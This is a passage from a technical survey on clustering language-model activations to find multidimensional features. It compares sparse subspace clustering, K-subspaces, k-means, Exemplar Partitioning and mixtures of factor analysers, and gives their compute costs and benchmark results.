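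*Is an Affine Constraint Needed for Affine Subspace Clustering?* (You, Li and colleagues, 2020) shows that the affine constraint has a negligible effect when the space has many more dimensions than the subspaces put together. The paper's guarantee for the constrained version requires at least $\sum_\ell d_\ell+n-1$ dimensions for $n$ subspaces of dimensions $d_\ell$. Ten planes therefore need 29 dimensions, and GPT-2 small's activations have 768. Leaving the constraint out also makes larger datasets practical, since existing solvers handled about 10,000 points with it and a million without it.

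That result is for randomly placed subspaces, and a model's planes may not be random. Suppose weekday names in English and French lie on parallel planes, shifted by a language feature. If the set contains equal numbers of both, subtracting the overall mean leaves the two planes on opposite sides of the origin, like the two lines. The constraint would then separate the names by language. Someone looking for a weekday feature would want both languages in one cluster, which is another reason to leave out the constraint.

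### Settings and signs of trouble

**Centring and scaling.** Without centring, the mean can hide the differences between activations. If the mean activation has length 10 and the rest of each activation has length 3, any two activations have a cosine similarity of about 0.92, whatever their groups. Almost any point can then substitute for any other, and the graph has no clear divisions. Scaling each centred activation to length 1 stops long and short vectors from getting very different weights, but it also moves points off a shifted plane, so it is a poor fit with the constraint above. Elhamifar and Vidal also divide each column of $C$ by its largest entry, which lowered their error on video tracking from 2.8 to 2.2 per cent.

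More elaborate cleaning can make the clustering worse. In their tests on photographs of ten people's faces, the clustering error was about 11 per cent on the raw images. Removing shadows and highlights separately for each person cut it to 0.9 per cent, but this requires already knowing the groups. Cleaning all the images together raised it slightly, to 11.5 per cent. They explain that joint cleaning tends to pull the data into one common subspace, which reduces the angles between groups. Subtracting an estimated background from a whole conditioned set could also reduce these angles.

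Each point has a largest absolute inner product with any other point, and $\mu$ is the smallest of these values. If the noise weight $\lambda$ is at most $1/\mu$, at least one point gets no weights, so Elhamifar and Vidal set $\lambda=\alpha/\mu$ with $\alpha$ above 1. They used $\alpha=800$ for video tracking, where a wide range of values worked about equally well. In the six-point example, $\mu$ is 16, so $\alpha=800$ gives $\lambda=50$, the last row of the table.

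Activations are much noisier than tracked points in a video. If $\lambda$ is too small, columns stay empty or link only near neighbours. If it is too large, the solver also reproduces the noise, and columns fill with small weights, up to 768 per column in GPT-2 small.

No choice of $\lambda$ can compensate for too much background. In the earlier example of a weekday circle of radius 1 in 768 dimensions, the circle contributes 1 to the inner product of two Tuesdays. The full background contributes a random amount with a standard deviation of $50/\sqrt{768}\approx1.8$. Many of the strongest links would therefore be accidental. If an SAE removes four fifths of the background, the standard deviation falls to about 0.4, and most of the strongest links should join points that share a feature.

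In a clean graph, the number of groups is the number of disconnected pieces. Noise adds a few weak links between the pieces. Elhamifar and Vidal found estimates from the graph so unreliable that they gave every algorithm in their comparison the true number. For a conditioned set, the true number is unknown. Choosing too few groups merges two planes, so PCA on the merged group shows four strong components, while choosing too many produces two groups that span the same plane. Trying several values takes little extra compute, because only the last step has to run again.

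The method doesn't need the dimension of each subspace in advance, and PCA on each finished group gives an estimate. But Elhamifar and Vidal cite a proof that a group in four or more dimensions can break into several disconnected pieces if its points are oddly distributed. The result looks the same as when you ask for too many groups. The pieces have nearly the same span, so one remedy is to merge groups whose subspaces are a small angle apart.

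A group needs more points than its subspace has dimensions, and preferably many more. Elhamifar and Vidal tested three four-dimensional subspaces in a 50-dimensional space, with 5 to 128 points in each. Errors fell to zero when there were enough points and the angles between the subspaces were large enough. When the angles were small, extra points made the clustering worse by adding wrong links.

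Weekdays have a further problem, which more data doesn't solve. If all the Tuesday activations sit near the same point on the circle, the method rebuilds each one from other Tuesdays, because that takes a total weight of about 1, compared with 1.60 for rebuilding it from Monday and Wednesday. The graph then splits into seven groups, one for each day, and the clustering doesn't recover the plane that contains them all.

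Elhamifar and Vidal give a small example of this in which three lines lie in one plane, and their method correctly returns three groups. They also describe an extra penalty that encourages all points to be rebuilt from the same few others. If the penalty is too strong, the method joins the three lines into one group. They treat this as an error, but for a weekday circle it is the desired result. A researcher could also average the activations for each day first. With seven evenly spaced averages, rebuilding Tuesday with the smallest total weight (ignoring signs) uses negative multiples of Friday and Saturday, for a total of 1.11. These links join all seven days into one group, but the averaging needs labels. Without labels, the simplest check is whether the centres of several groups lie in a common plane.

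### Fitting the subspaces directly

K-subspaces avoids this problem, because a group is whatever fits one subspace, however its points are spread. It minimises

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i\in G_k}\lVert x_i-U_kU_k^\top x_i\rVert^2 ,$$

where $G_k$ is group $k$ and the columns of $U_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span its subspace. The algorithm starts from a guess, assigns each point to the subspace nearest to it, refits each subspace with PCA on its points, and repeats until the groups stop changing. With two-dimensional subspaces, all seven weekdays fit one plane with no error, so there is nothing to gain from splitting them up. A mixture of factor analysers is a probabilistic relative of this method.

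The researcher has to choose both the number of subspaces and their dimensions. *A Unifying Family of Data-Adaptive Partitioning Algorithms* (2024) gives an example with two planes and a line. K-subspaces missed the true grouping when it was set to fit four subspaces with seven dimensions in total. On activations, a spare dimension in a subspace would probably fit a strong background direction.

In *Convergence and Recovery Guarantees of the K-Subspaces Method for Subspace Clustering*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2022) choose each group's dimension during the run by finding the largest drop between successive PCA variances. They prove that this finds the right dimensions if the starting guess is good enough and the data have no noise. With a background like Pythia's, where one direction holds most of the variance, the largest drop would come after that direction, so the rule would choose a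 single dimension.

A poor starting guess can also leave the algorithm stuck on a wrong answer. In one test by Wang and colleagues, the algorithm got stuck from a random start but reached the correct groups within ten rounds from a start based on inner products between points. *Subspace Clustering using Ensembles of K-Subspaces* (2017) instead runs the algorithm from many random starts, counts how often each pair of points lands in the same group, and applies spectral clustering to the counts. If the groups change a lot from one start to the next, the settings may also be wrong.

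K-subspaces is more accurate on some datasets and sparse subspace clustering on others. Wang and colleagues compared the two, reporting each method's best result over ten runs. K-subspaces grouped 82 per cent of one set of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 66 per cent for sparse subspace clustering. On faces, K-subspaces scored 72 per cent and sparse subspace clustering 83 per cent.

### Memory and computing time

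Sparse subspace clustering compares every point with every other, so the size of a full affinity matrix grows with the square of the number of points. At four bytes an entry, the sizes are:

| Points | Full matrix |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 activations | 4 TB |
| 65,536 latents, as in the Mistral SAE | 17 GB |
| 20,000 activations in a conditioned set | 1.6 GB |

Conditioning therefore makes the method practical to run as well as more likely to work. The solver that Elhamifar and Vidal describe keeps several matrices of this size at once, so 20,000 activations need perhaps 6 to 8 GB. In tests by Wang and colleagues, sparse subspace clustering ran out of memory on a machine with 180 GB when applied to MNIST, a large collection of handwritten digits, while K-subspaces finished in about 30 seconds and grouped 98 per cent of the digits correctly. The memory and time per round that K-subspaces needs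 grow only in proportion to the number of points, so it could run on a million activations without conditioning, but those activations would still lie in sums of many subspaces.

Time can be a tighter limit than memory. *Scalable Sparse Subspace Clustering by Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (You, Robinson and Vidal, 2015) replaces the optimisation with a greedy search that adds one point at a time to each combination. On 6,000 images of digits, the original method took 13,605 seconds and the greedy search took 761. The greedy search put 33 per cent of its weight on points from the wrong groups, compared with 16 per cent for the original method, but its final grouping was more accurate, at 91 per cent against 86. The paper also tests it on about 100,000 artificial points.

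If the times kept growing at the same rate, 20,000 points would take about three and a half days with the original method and three hours with the greedy one. Those timings come from code more than a decade old, and a GPU should be far quicker. After some setup, each step of the original solver mostly multiplies two $N\times N$ matrices. With 20,000 points, this takes about $1.6\times10^{13}$ operations, or roughly a second at the peak speed of a V100, the GPU Engels and colleagues used for their SAEs. A few hundred steps would take several minutes.

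The greedy shortcut may work poorly on activations. Hashemi and Vikalo (2017), in *Accelerated Sparse Subspace Clustering*, report that it performs poorly when points are very similar, as activations for one token often are, and propose a more careful greedy search. *Active Orthogonal Matching Pursuit for Sparse Subspace Clustering* (2017) describes the other common way to reduce computation, reducing the number of dimensions before clustering. Random projections roughly preserve the angles between subspaces. PCA is riskier because the directions it keeps may be mostly background.

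### The two routes compared

Most of the computing happens before and after clustering the latents, because the similarities come from a single matrix product with no optimisation. Engels and colleagues spent about 60 hours on one V100 caching Mistral's activations on a billion tokens, and another 36 hours training SAEs on them. Plotting each cluster for inspection then took up to 20 minutes, or up to 670 hours of machine time for about 2,000 clusters, spread over multiple computers. Much of this plotting time is probably avoidable, because their procedure goes back over the activations for every cluster, when it could store the active latents once and reuse them.

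At the same speed, collecting a conditioned set takes little time. If one token in 1,000 is a weekday, 20,000 weekday activations require 20 million tokens, or a little over an hour. It is faster to search the text first and run the model only on matching passages. Running it on 20,000 passages of 100 tokens would take about seven minutes, even for a word that appears once in a million tokens. Searching works only when the text itself shows where the feature is likely to be active.

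| | Clustering latents (Mistral 7B) | Clustering a conditioned set of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting activations | 60 hours | minutes to about an hour |
| Training SAEs | 36 hours | none, unless the subtraction uses one |
| Full similarity matrix | 17 GB | 1.6 GB |
| Plotting | up to 20 minutes per cluster | seconds per group |
| Coverage | everything the SAE learned at one layer | one choice of tokens at one layer |

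Clustering activations saves the work of training an SAE only if no other step needs one. Conditioning on a fixed template or regressing out known properties doesn't require an SAE, but subtracting an SAE's reconstruction, or all but a few of its latents, requires the same SAE as the SAE-based route. If a public SAE is available, as it was for Engels and colleagues with GPT-2, neither route requires training one. The remaining work is clustering and inspection, where clustering activations has a much smaller advantage.

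The last row of the table matters most for an open-ended search. Clustering the latents once covers every feature the SAE learned at that layer, while a conditioned set covers only the features that vary within it. Each new set also needs its own activations, background estimate, noise weight and number of groups. At a little over an hour of GPU time per set, about 80 sets would take as long as the SAEs did, which was 96 hours.

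Inspection time also adds up. Ten groups from one set take perhaps ten minutes to inspect, but 200 sets would produce as many plots as the Mistral search. Changing the noise weight means solving the whole problem again and inspecting new groups. For a researcher with five or ten specific guesses, conditioned sets will take far less work than training an SAE, but for someone who wants to survey a whole layer, they probably won't.

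## Results from grouping activations by distance

The simplest way to cluster activations is to group those that lie close together, without looking for subspaces. This needs little compute, works on ordinary text without conditioning, and often gives groups that people can easily interpret. But the groups reflect whatever differs most between activations, which is usually the current word and its grammatical role. A weaker feature that appears in many contexts, such as the day of the week, tends to be scattered across many groups.

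### Early work on BERT

Before SAEs became common, researchers clustered the activations of smaller models such as Google's BERT and called this latent concept analysis. They used hierarchical clustering, which starts with every activation as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the most similar pair. This requires storing the distance between every pair of activations, so memory runs out quickly. In *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2023) compared hierarchical clustering with k-means. They used each method to produce 600 clusters and counted a cluster as aligned if at least 95 per cent of its words shared a linguistic label, such as "past-tense verb".

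On the same 245,000 words, 60 per cent of the k-means clusters matched a part of speech, compared with 48 per cent of the hierarchical clusters. Hierarchical clustering needed 450 GB of memory for this set, while k-means clustered the full set of 906,000 words in under 14 GB. With the full set, the share of k-means clusters that matched a part of speech rose to 68 per cent.

These scores come from copies of BERT that Hawasly and colleagues fine-tuned to predict the same labels, so that they would have something to score the clusters against. They found far fewer aligned clusters in the upper layers of the original model. On layer 20 of Llama-2-7B, which had no such fine-tuning, the figure was 27.5 per cent. Presumably the fine-tuning made part of speech one of the largest differences between activations, so k-means grouped them by it.

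### Recursive k-means on Qwen

The 2026 experiment mentioned earlier applied k-means to a more recent model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its author collected about 25 million activations at layer 20 from 50,000 documents, subtracted their mean and scaled each one to length 1. The author ran k-means on a random million of them to get 64 clusters, then repeatedly split every cluster in two until there were 2,048.

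Many of the clusters are easy to name. The first 64 include clusters for adjectives, verbs, place names and drug codes. A cluster of nouns splits into objects, spaces, concepts and groups of people. Other splits make less sense. The verb cluster, for example, splits into two halves that both contain "is", "was", "are" and "be".

Three of the finest-grained clusters contain the word "in". One has it after a verb, another in medical text, and the third at the start of a sentence. Each cluster therefore captures a combination of the word and its context, and none of the three is a cluster for medical text in general.

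To measure how coherent the clusters are, the author gave a language model two sets of 20 text snippets, each snippet with one token marked. One set came from a single cluster, and the other took one snippet from each of 20 different clusters. The model had to pick the set from the single cluster, so guessing would score 50 per cent. It was right about 97 per cent of the time, compared with about 79 per cent when the test used an SAE's latents instead of clusters.

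The author points out that the comparison may favour the clusters. Both tests used the 20 strongest examples of each cluster or latent. With 64 clusters, each cluster had about 161,000 candidates, so the judge saw the top 0.01 per cent. Each of the SAE's 65,536 latents had only about 39 candidates, so the judge saw roughly the top half, including weak examples that are often hard to interpret. Using 2,048 clusters narrows the gap, but the judge still saw only about the top 0.4 per cent. A fairer test would take the same fraction of candidates from each cluster and latent.

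The judge can also pass the test easily by noticing which word is marked, which has little to do with features. If a cluster contains only the word "in", the judge sees 20 snippets with "in" marked and 20 with unrelated words marked, and can tell them apart by the word alone. Drawing the decoys from other clusters of the same word would show whether the judge can also recognise the context.

The author then patched cluster centres into the model by replacing the activation at a prompt's last token with one that pointed in the direction of a chosen centre, at the original distance from the mean. After a prompt ending in "import java", the unpatched model continued with Java's standard packages. When patched with the centre of a cluster for "org", it continued with packages whose names start with "org". In a second example, patching in the centre of a cluster for sentence-final full stops made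 the model start a new sentence in the middle of an old one.

These two examples show that a centre is close enough to a real activation for the model to use it. They don't isolate a feature, because the patch overwrites the whole activation, including information about the word, its grammar and any topic the cluster shares. Patching in the activation of an actual "org" token would probably have had much the same effect.

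The author concludes that clustering can recover features, and defines a feature as a direction that is interpretable to people and useful to the model. A cluster centre may well meet that definition, but it is a single vector, so it can't be a multidimensional feature in the sense of Engels and colleagues. Finding a plane would require comparing several centres or fitting a subspace inside each cluster.

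### Exemplar Partitioning

K-means requires the number of clusters in advance, and its centres move as it runs. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) avoids both problems with a version of the leaders algorithm, an old method that Hawasly and colleagues had used to shrink their data before hierarchical clustering. This version reads the activations once, in a stream, and keeps each cluster's first member as a fixed reference point, called an exemplar.

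The method first takes a sample of activations, computes their mean $\mu$, and measures the distances between pairs. The user chooses a percentile $p$, and the $p$-th percentile of those distances becomes the threshold $\theta_p$. Each activation $a$ in the stream then becomes a direction,

$$\phi(a)=\frac{a-\mu}{\lVert a-\mu\rVert},$$

and the method finds the exemplar nearest to it by cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity. If that exemplar is within $\theta_p$, the activation joins its region. Otherwise the activation becomes the exemplar of a new region. The process stops when a full batch of 16,384 activations creates no new region.

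Fixed exemplars keep the regions from drifting. A running average would tend to move towards the overall mean as a region gained members, and the region would absorb more and more of the stream. The finished regions divide up the whole space, and each new activation belongs to the region with the nearest exemplar.

A smaller $p$ gives a stricter threshold and more regions. On layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, Rumbelow got 226 regions at the eighth percentile and 5,796 at the first. The first-percentile run used 3.6 million activations, about 1,100 times fewer than the four billion used to train the Gemma Scope SAEs for the same model. It is less clear how much compute this saves, because the method compares each activation with thousands of exemplars.

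The regions can be very wide. At the tenth percentile on layer 12 of the base model, the threshold was a cosine distance of 0.874, so two activations could share a region even when their directions were 83 degrees apart, which is nearly perpendicular. This would be expected if each activation is a sum of many features and any two activations have only a few of them in common.

Scaling every activation to length 1 also discards its strength, so the method can't separate features that differ only in strength. Rumbelow lists this as a limitation and suggests trying other distance measures.

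### Detecting concepts on AxBench

The main test of the regions uses a benchmark from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which has 500 concepts taken from descriptions of SAE latents. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote passages that include it. Most of the passages without the concept are ordinary responses from the model under study. The rest are harder cases in which GPT-4o mini used a related word in a different sense. A detector scores every passage, and its AUROC is the probability that a random passage with the concept scores higher than a random passage without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

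Rumbelow built the regions from general text without labels, then used labelled passages to choose one region for each concept. The fairest comparison is with an SAE whose latents are chosen in the same way. On layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, the results were:

| Detector | Use of the labels | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | compute a direction | 0.946 |
| Exemplar Partitioning | choose one of 5,796 regions | 0.937 |
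| Bag of words | train a classifier on word counts | 0.931 |
| Best SAE latent | choose one of 16,384 latents | 0.911 |
| SAE latent the concept came from | none | 0.755 |

The score of 0.937 uses the average direction of a region's members. Using the exemplar instead lowers it to 0.832. An earlier version of the paper reported the opposite order, with 0.864 for averages and 0.881 for exemplars. Only the 0.937 is higher than the SAE latents' score of 0.911, so the regions' lead depends on using the average.

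The bag-of-words classifier counts the words in a passage and uses no activations, yet it comes within 0.006 of the regions' score and beats the best SAE latents. Most of the benchmark's concepts must therefore be detectable from vocabulary alone. Wu and colleagues say that the classifier exploits statistical biases in text written by language models, and that their list of concepts leans towards individual tokens. A classifier may also get some of its score by detecting which model wrote a passage, since the passages with a concept and most of those without it come from different models.

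The regions can still be useful because they exist before anyone names a concept, while the bag of words needs a new classifier for each concept. But a region that only collected activations for one word or a few related words could score very well here, so the high score is weak evidence that regions represent anything more abstract.

The benchmark also couldn't reveal a multidimensional feature even if the regions contained one, because it only tests whether a concept is present. A detector that responded equally to all seven days would get a perfect score for the concept "days of the week" without distinguishing Monday from Thursday.

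### How much the regions depend on the order of the text

The first activation to arrive in an empty part of the space becomes an exemplar, so a different order of text gives different regions. Rumbelow built regions on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with the text in five different orders, and matched them one to one between runs. How well a region reproduces is partly predictable from a single run, using the statistic

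$$D_i=\log_{10}(N_i c_i^2).$$

Here $N_i$ is the number of activations in region $i$, and $c_i$ is the length of the average of their directions. $c_i$ equals 1 if they all point the same way and is smaller if they spread out. Large, tight regions therefore get the highest values.

The rank correlation between $D_i$ and how well a region matched across runs was about 0.68. The average cosine similarity between matches was 0.80 to 0.83 in the top fifth of regions and 0.59 to 0.62 in the bottom fifth. Both are much higher than for random directions in 2,304 dimensions. But a similarity of 0.6 is an angle of 53 degrees, slightly more than the angle between neighbouring days on the weekday circle. The exemplar's exact direction therefore means little for the less stable regions, though a researcher can use $D_i$ to discard them before interpreting the rest.

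The regions also differ a good deal from SAE latents. Rumbelow compared the tokens in each region with the tokens on which each latent is most active. With about 200 regions, one in five had a close counterpart among the latents. With the finest set of regions, only about 7 per cent of the latents had a counterpart. Some of what the latents represent may contribute too little to the activation to determine which exemplar is nearest.

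### Finer regions and weaker features

In a small experiment, Rumbelow tested grouping by distance on a weaker feature. Each prompt is a number, a colour in brackets and a different colour, such as "40 (blue) red". There are 50 prompts for each of the six ordered pairs of red, blue and yellow. The activations come from the last token at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, so the last colour is the current word and the bracketed colour is part of its context.

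If the method could separate the two features, some setting should group the prompts by the bracketed colour, whatever the last colour is. The table shows how well the regions agree with the last colour and with the ordered pair. The measure is the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random grouping.

| Percentile | Regions | Agreement with last colour | Agreement with colour pair |
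|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3 | 1.000 | 0.567 |
| 22 | 5 | 0.725 | 0.821 |
| 18 | 7 | 0.558 | 0.988 |
| 16 | 9 | 0.529 | 0.952 |
| 10 | 29 | 0.213 | 0.463 |

With three regions, the grouping follows the last colour exactly. As the threshold tightens, the regions for red, blue and yellow each split by the bracketed colour, and a separate search found a setting with exactly one region for each pair of colours. Tightening the threshold further splits the pairs as well, perhaps because of the numbers. The grouping never follows the bracketed colour alone.

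A second version makes this clearer by allowing only red and blue as the last colour, so yellow appears only in brackets. The coarse setting gives two regions, one for red and one for blue. The fine setting gives four: "(blue) red", "(yellow) red", "(red) blue" and "(yellow) blue". Yellow divides both coarse regions, but no region contains all the yellow prompts and nothing else.

No threshold would help, because any threshold wide enough to collect the prompts with yellow in brackets also includes prompts without yellow. Suppose the two colours contribute roughly perpendicular parts to the activation. Changing only the last colour moves the activation a squared distance $A$, and changing only the bracketed colour moves it a smaller squared distance $B$. If "(yellow) red" is the exemplar, the threshold must be at least $\sqrt A$ for its region to include "(yellow) blue". But "(blue) red"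 is only $\sqrt B$ away, so the region includes it too. K-means also favours the stronger feature, because it minimises the squared distances within clusters.

Separating a weak feature from its neighbours takes smaller regions, and the number needed grows with the number of combinations of stronger features. Giving each set of active features its own subspace has the same problem. With ten stronger properties of two values each, splitting every combination by an eleventh two-valued property takes $2^{11}=2{,}048$ regions, which is the total number of clusters in the Qwen experiment. Each value of the eleventh property would be spread over 1,024 regions, and nothing would indicate that those regions belong together.

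Weekdays have the same problem. Suppose clustering separates the seven days perfectly but also splits each day by three kinds of context, as it did with "in", producing 21 clusters. Averaging over contexts could still show the circle, but a researcher who didn't already know which clusters belonged to which day would have to find the right 21 among thousands.

The distances in the colour experiment suggest that the model's representations of yellow before red and yellow before blue have something in common, and that the method is wrong to put them in separate regions. With three regions, the nearest exemplar always belongs to the last colour, the second nearest to the bracketed colour, and the farthest to the absent colour. So a bracketed yellow brings the activation closer to the yellow region whether the last colour is red or blue.

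Adding green as a fourth colour would allow a more direct test. A researcher could subtract the average activation for "(blue) red" from the average for "(yellow) red", then subtract the average for "(blue) green" from the average for "(yellow) green". If the model adds the same vector for a bracketed colour whatever the last colour is, the two differences should be nearly equal.

The ranking of distances also shows that an activation contains information about the weaker feature which is missing from its region label. Using the distances to all the exemplars recovers some of this information. But as Rumbelow notes, these distances don't split the activation into parts that sum to it, so they don't give the subspace in which the bracketed colour varies.

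### When the feature is the largest difference

Grouping activations by distance works better when little varies besides the feature of interest. Rumbelow tested it on 21 models, each fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word. Rumbelow ran each of these models and the original model on the same prompts, took activations from two positions just before the reply, and listed the regions that only the fine-tuned model reached. Because the prompts and positions were the same, the two models' activations had much in common, and the secret word was likely to be one of the main differences.

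For 17 of the 21 models, at least one region on the list had the secret among its four closest tokens. For two more, the regions gave related words, such as "musicians" for "song". For the remaining two, whose secrets were "rock" and "salt", no region was readable, and looking at other layers didn't help.

Choosing the best region from each list required knowing the answer. A rule that considered only the two regions with the most extra activations from the fine-tuned model found the secret in 13 of the 21 cases. It missed "cat", "chair", "cloud" and "blue", although all four had readable regions elsewhere on the lists. So even here, the target feature did not always fill the largest regions.

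## Results from fitting subspaces to activations

K-means and exemplar regions put each activation in one group but don't show how the activations vary within it. Subspace methods also find the directions of variation, but they have to assume how many subspaces an activation can occupy at once. Ordinary subspace clustering assumes one. If an activation is a sum of several features, as superposition implies, the method has to identify several subspaces for each activation, which is much harder. Researchers have tried both approaches, as well as one that gives every activation a component in every subspace.

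### Sparse subspace clustering on image classifiers

The closest precedent for clustering a language model's activations by subspace comes from vision. In *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)*, Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2022) studied VGG16 and ResNet50, two networks that classify photographs. Each layer of these networks computes a vector of activations for every position on a grid laid over the image. The researchers treated each vector as a data point, much as one would treat each token's vector in a text.

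They usually conditioned on class by taking images from a single one, such as basketball. They rebuilt each vector from a few of the others, using a variant of Elhamifar and Vidal's method that works better on large samples. They discarded the vectors that needed the largest total weights, since these are probably outliers, and repeated the reconstruction for the rest. They then used spectral clustering to divide the vectors into five groups and PCA to find a basis for each group's subspace. They did not subtract any background.

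At the last convolutional layer of VGG16, the activations for basketball images formed five groups. Four matched shirts, heads, the ball, and the gym's floor and walls, and the fifth didn't match anything in the test images. PCA on the same vectors, with each component treated as a concept, missed the ball and used separate directions for different kinds of shirt. It did better on golden retrievers, which look more alike, although it still used two directions for the nose.

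Some of this advantage may come from the clustering rather than the extra dimensions. After reducing each subspace to its first principal component, the researchers concluded that a single direction found through clustering can still be useful.

They also checked whether different data give the same subspaces. They found four groups in each of four vehicle classes and four more in all the vehicle images together, which made 20 subspaces. To compare two subspaces, they measured the angles $\theta_i$ between them, starting with the closest pair of directions, and computed

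$$d=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\theta_i^2} .$$

The wheel subspaces from different classes lay close together and far from the subspaces for backgrounds. The wheel subspace from trailer trucks also located the wheels of other vehicles. Distance here is the sum of the angles between two subspaces, and there are only as many angles as the smaller subspace has dimensions, so low-dimensional subspaces tend to look closer than they should. The same comparison would still be useful on text, for example to see whether news and fiction give the same weekday plane.

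In a final test on ResNet50, the researchers removed the parts of each image that belonged to the most relevant concepts and filled the gaps with plausible surroundings. For the same share of pixels removed, accuracy fell more with their concepts than with concepts from PCA or from k-means on image segments. They note that the result depends partly on how the gaps are filled, and that the test evaluates the ranking of the concepts as well as the concepts themselves.

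Images suit this method better than text. A position on the grid mostly shows one thing, such as a wheel or a stretch of road, so it's plausible that the position's activation lies near one subspace. A token's activation in a language model usually has no single dominant part.

### Mixtures of factor analysers

A mixture of factor analysers (MFA) also assigns each activation to one group, but each group has a centre as well as a subspace. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran and colleagues fitted MFAs to Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They model an activation in region $k$ as

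$$x=\mu_k+W_kz+\epsilon ,$$

where $\mu_k$ is the region's centre, the columns of $W_k$ are its directions, $z$ is the position along them and $\epsilon$ is noise. Both $z$ and $\epsilon$ are Gaussian. If $\Psi$ is the diagonal matrix of noise variances, which all regions share, the activations in region $k$ form a Gaussian cloud with covariance $W_kW_k^\top+\Psi$. Rotating the columns of $W_k$ among themselves gives the same cloud, so the subspace is meaningful but the individual directions may not be.

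To split up a new activation, one finds the most probable region and estimates the position within it:

$$\hat z=(I+W_k^\top\Psi^{-1}W_k)^{-1}W_k^\top\Psi^{-1}(x-\mu_k) .$$

The estimate falls short of the true position when a direction is noisy. If a direction has variance $v$ and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the estimate recovers a share $v/(v+\sigma^2)$ of the displacement. In the earlier weekday circle example, where the circle has a variance of 0.5 per direction and the noise has a variance of 0.065 in every direction, the share is about 88 per cent.

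Shafran and colleagues trained 12 of these mixtures, at two layers of each model, with 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions and ten directions per region. They trained each mixture on 100 million activations by gradient descent on the likelihood. They set the initial centres by running k-means on 4 million activations, so each region began as a group of nearby activations. When they started from random centres instead, training took about 39,000 steps rather than 28,000 and ended with a worse fit.

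Using more regions leaves less data in each one. With 32,000 regions, the average region has about 3,100 activations. By the random-matrix estimate, PCA can then find a direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions only if the direction's variance is nearly as large as the background's. With 1,000 regions, 15 per cent of the background's variance would be enough, but those regions are wider and mix more contexts.

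### Narrow regions, broad regions and their neighbours

Some regions are narrow, such as one in Llama that covers the token "National". Its directions separate historic registers, sports leagues, and committees or congresses. Other regions are broad, such as one for film genres that has one direction for fantasy, one for television series, and one for detective and spy stories. Adding regions made most of Gemma's regions narrow, while Llama's stayed mostly broad even with 32,000 regions.

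Using a narrow region is roughly like conditioning on one token, except that nobody has to choose the token. Using a broad region is more like conditioning on a class of words, so a region that held all seven weekday names could have the weekday plane among its directions.

But the ten directions capture only a modest part of the variation. K-means with the same number of centres left 1.3 to 1.5 times as much squared error, so the directions remove roughly a quarter to a third of the error left by centres alone. The mixture model treats the remaining variation as noise, although it must include many other features. SAEs reconstructed the activations more accurately than the mixtures in 8 of 12 comparisons. The exceptions were the largest mixture at layer 18 of Gemma and all three mixtures at layer 8 of Llama.

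Related regions often lie next to each other. Shafran and colleagues took 670 regions from the 8,000-region mixtures and asked a language model whether each region's three nearest neighbours shared its theme. At least one neighbour did for 61 per cent of regions, at least two for 36 per cent, and all three for 20 per cent. Repeating the count with randomly chosen regions in place of the neighbours would show how much of this is due to chance. They suggest that a group of nearby regions, rather than a single region, often represents a concept. For example, one neighbourhood has separate regions for happiness, surprise and other emotions.

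This makes it harder to recover a whole feature. Suppose one region covers Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. On a circle of radius 1, these days form an arc with a variance of 0.41 along its length and 0.03 across it. The background's variance in the earlier example is 0.065 per direction, so the second dimension could easily fall outside the region's top ten directions, and the days would then appear to lie on a line. If each day had its own region, nearly all the information about the circle would be in the regions' centres rather than their directions.

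Someone would then have to work out which regions belong together, the same problem Engels and colleagues faced with latents. Distance between centres is an imperfect guide, because centres also differ in topic and grammar. Even a region that held all seven days wouldn't by itself show that the days form a multidimensional feature, because a rotation can always split a Gaussian into independent parts.

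### Regions as variables the model uses

Shafran and colleagues also tested whether changing an activation's region or its position within the region changes the model's answers. They used two tasks from a benchmark called MIB. In RAVEL, the aim is to change one fact about an entity, such as a city's continent, country or language. In MCQA, the aim is to change which position the model treats as the right answer to a multiple-choice question. A method chooses some components of the activation and swaps in their values from another prompt. The scores are percentages, where higher is better:

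| Model | Task | MFA | SAE | PCA | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Continent | 85.7 | 71.7 | 70.0 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| | Language | 64.0 | 58.9 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| | Country | 60.0 | 56.1 | 53.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| | MCQA | 80.2 | 64.9 | 77.9 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Continent | 81.6 | 70.6 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| | Language | 67.3 | 56.8 | 57.0 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| | Country | 62.8 | 57.6 | 54.0 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
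| | MCQA | 70.5 | 65.6 | 74.3 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

PCA, SAEs and MFAs find their components without labels, then use labels to choose which components to swap. DBM uses labels to choose among the activation's own coordinates, and DAS uses them to learn a new subspace. The MFA beat the SAE on all eight tests and beat DBM on five. It did slightly better than DAS on continents but much worse on MCQA.

The mixtures in this test were much smaller than the ones described above. Shafran and colleagues fitted them to the benchmark's own training prompts, with 25 or 50 regions for RAVEL and 100 or 250 for MCQA, and reported the best settings. The SAEs were trained on general text, so the MFAs' lead may come partly from being fitted to a conditioned set. In the MAxBench results, where the MFA's regions came from general text, PCA on a conditioned set did better than the MFA on every model.

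On Gemma, the researchers repeated the test using only the centres. The RAVEL scores hardly changed, but MCQA fell from 80 to 39 per cent. They also tried a single factor analyser, which has one centre and one subspace for all the data. It matched the mixture on RAVEL but reached only 35 per cent on MCQA. Either the centres alone or one shared subspace is enough for RAVEL, so the RAVEL scores aren't evidence that different regions need different subspaces.

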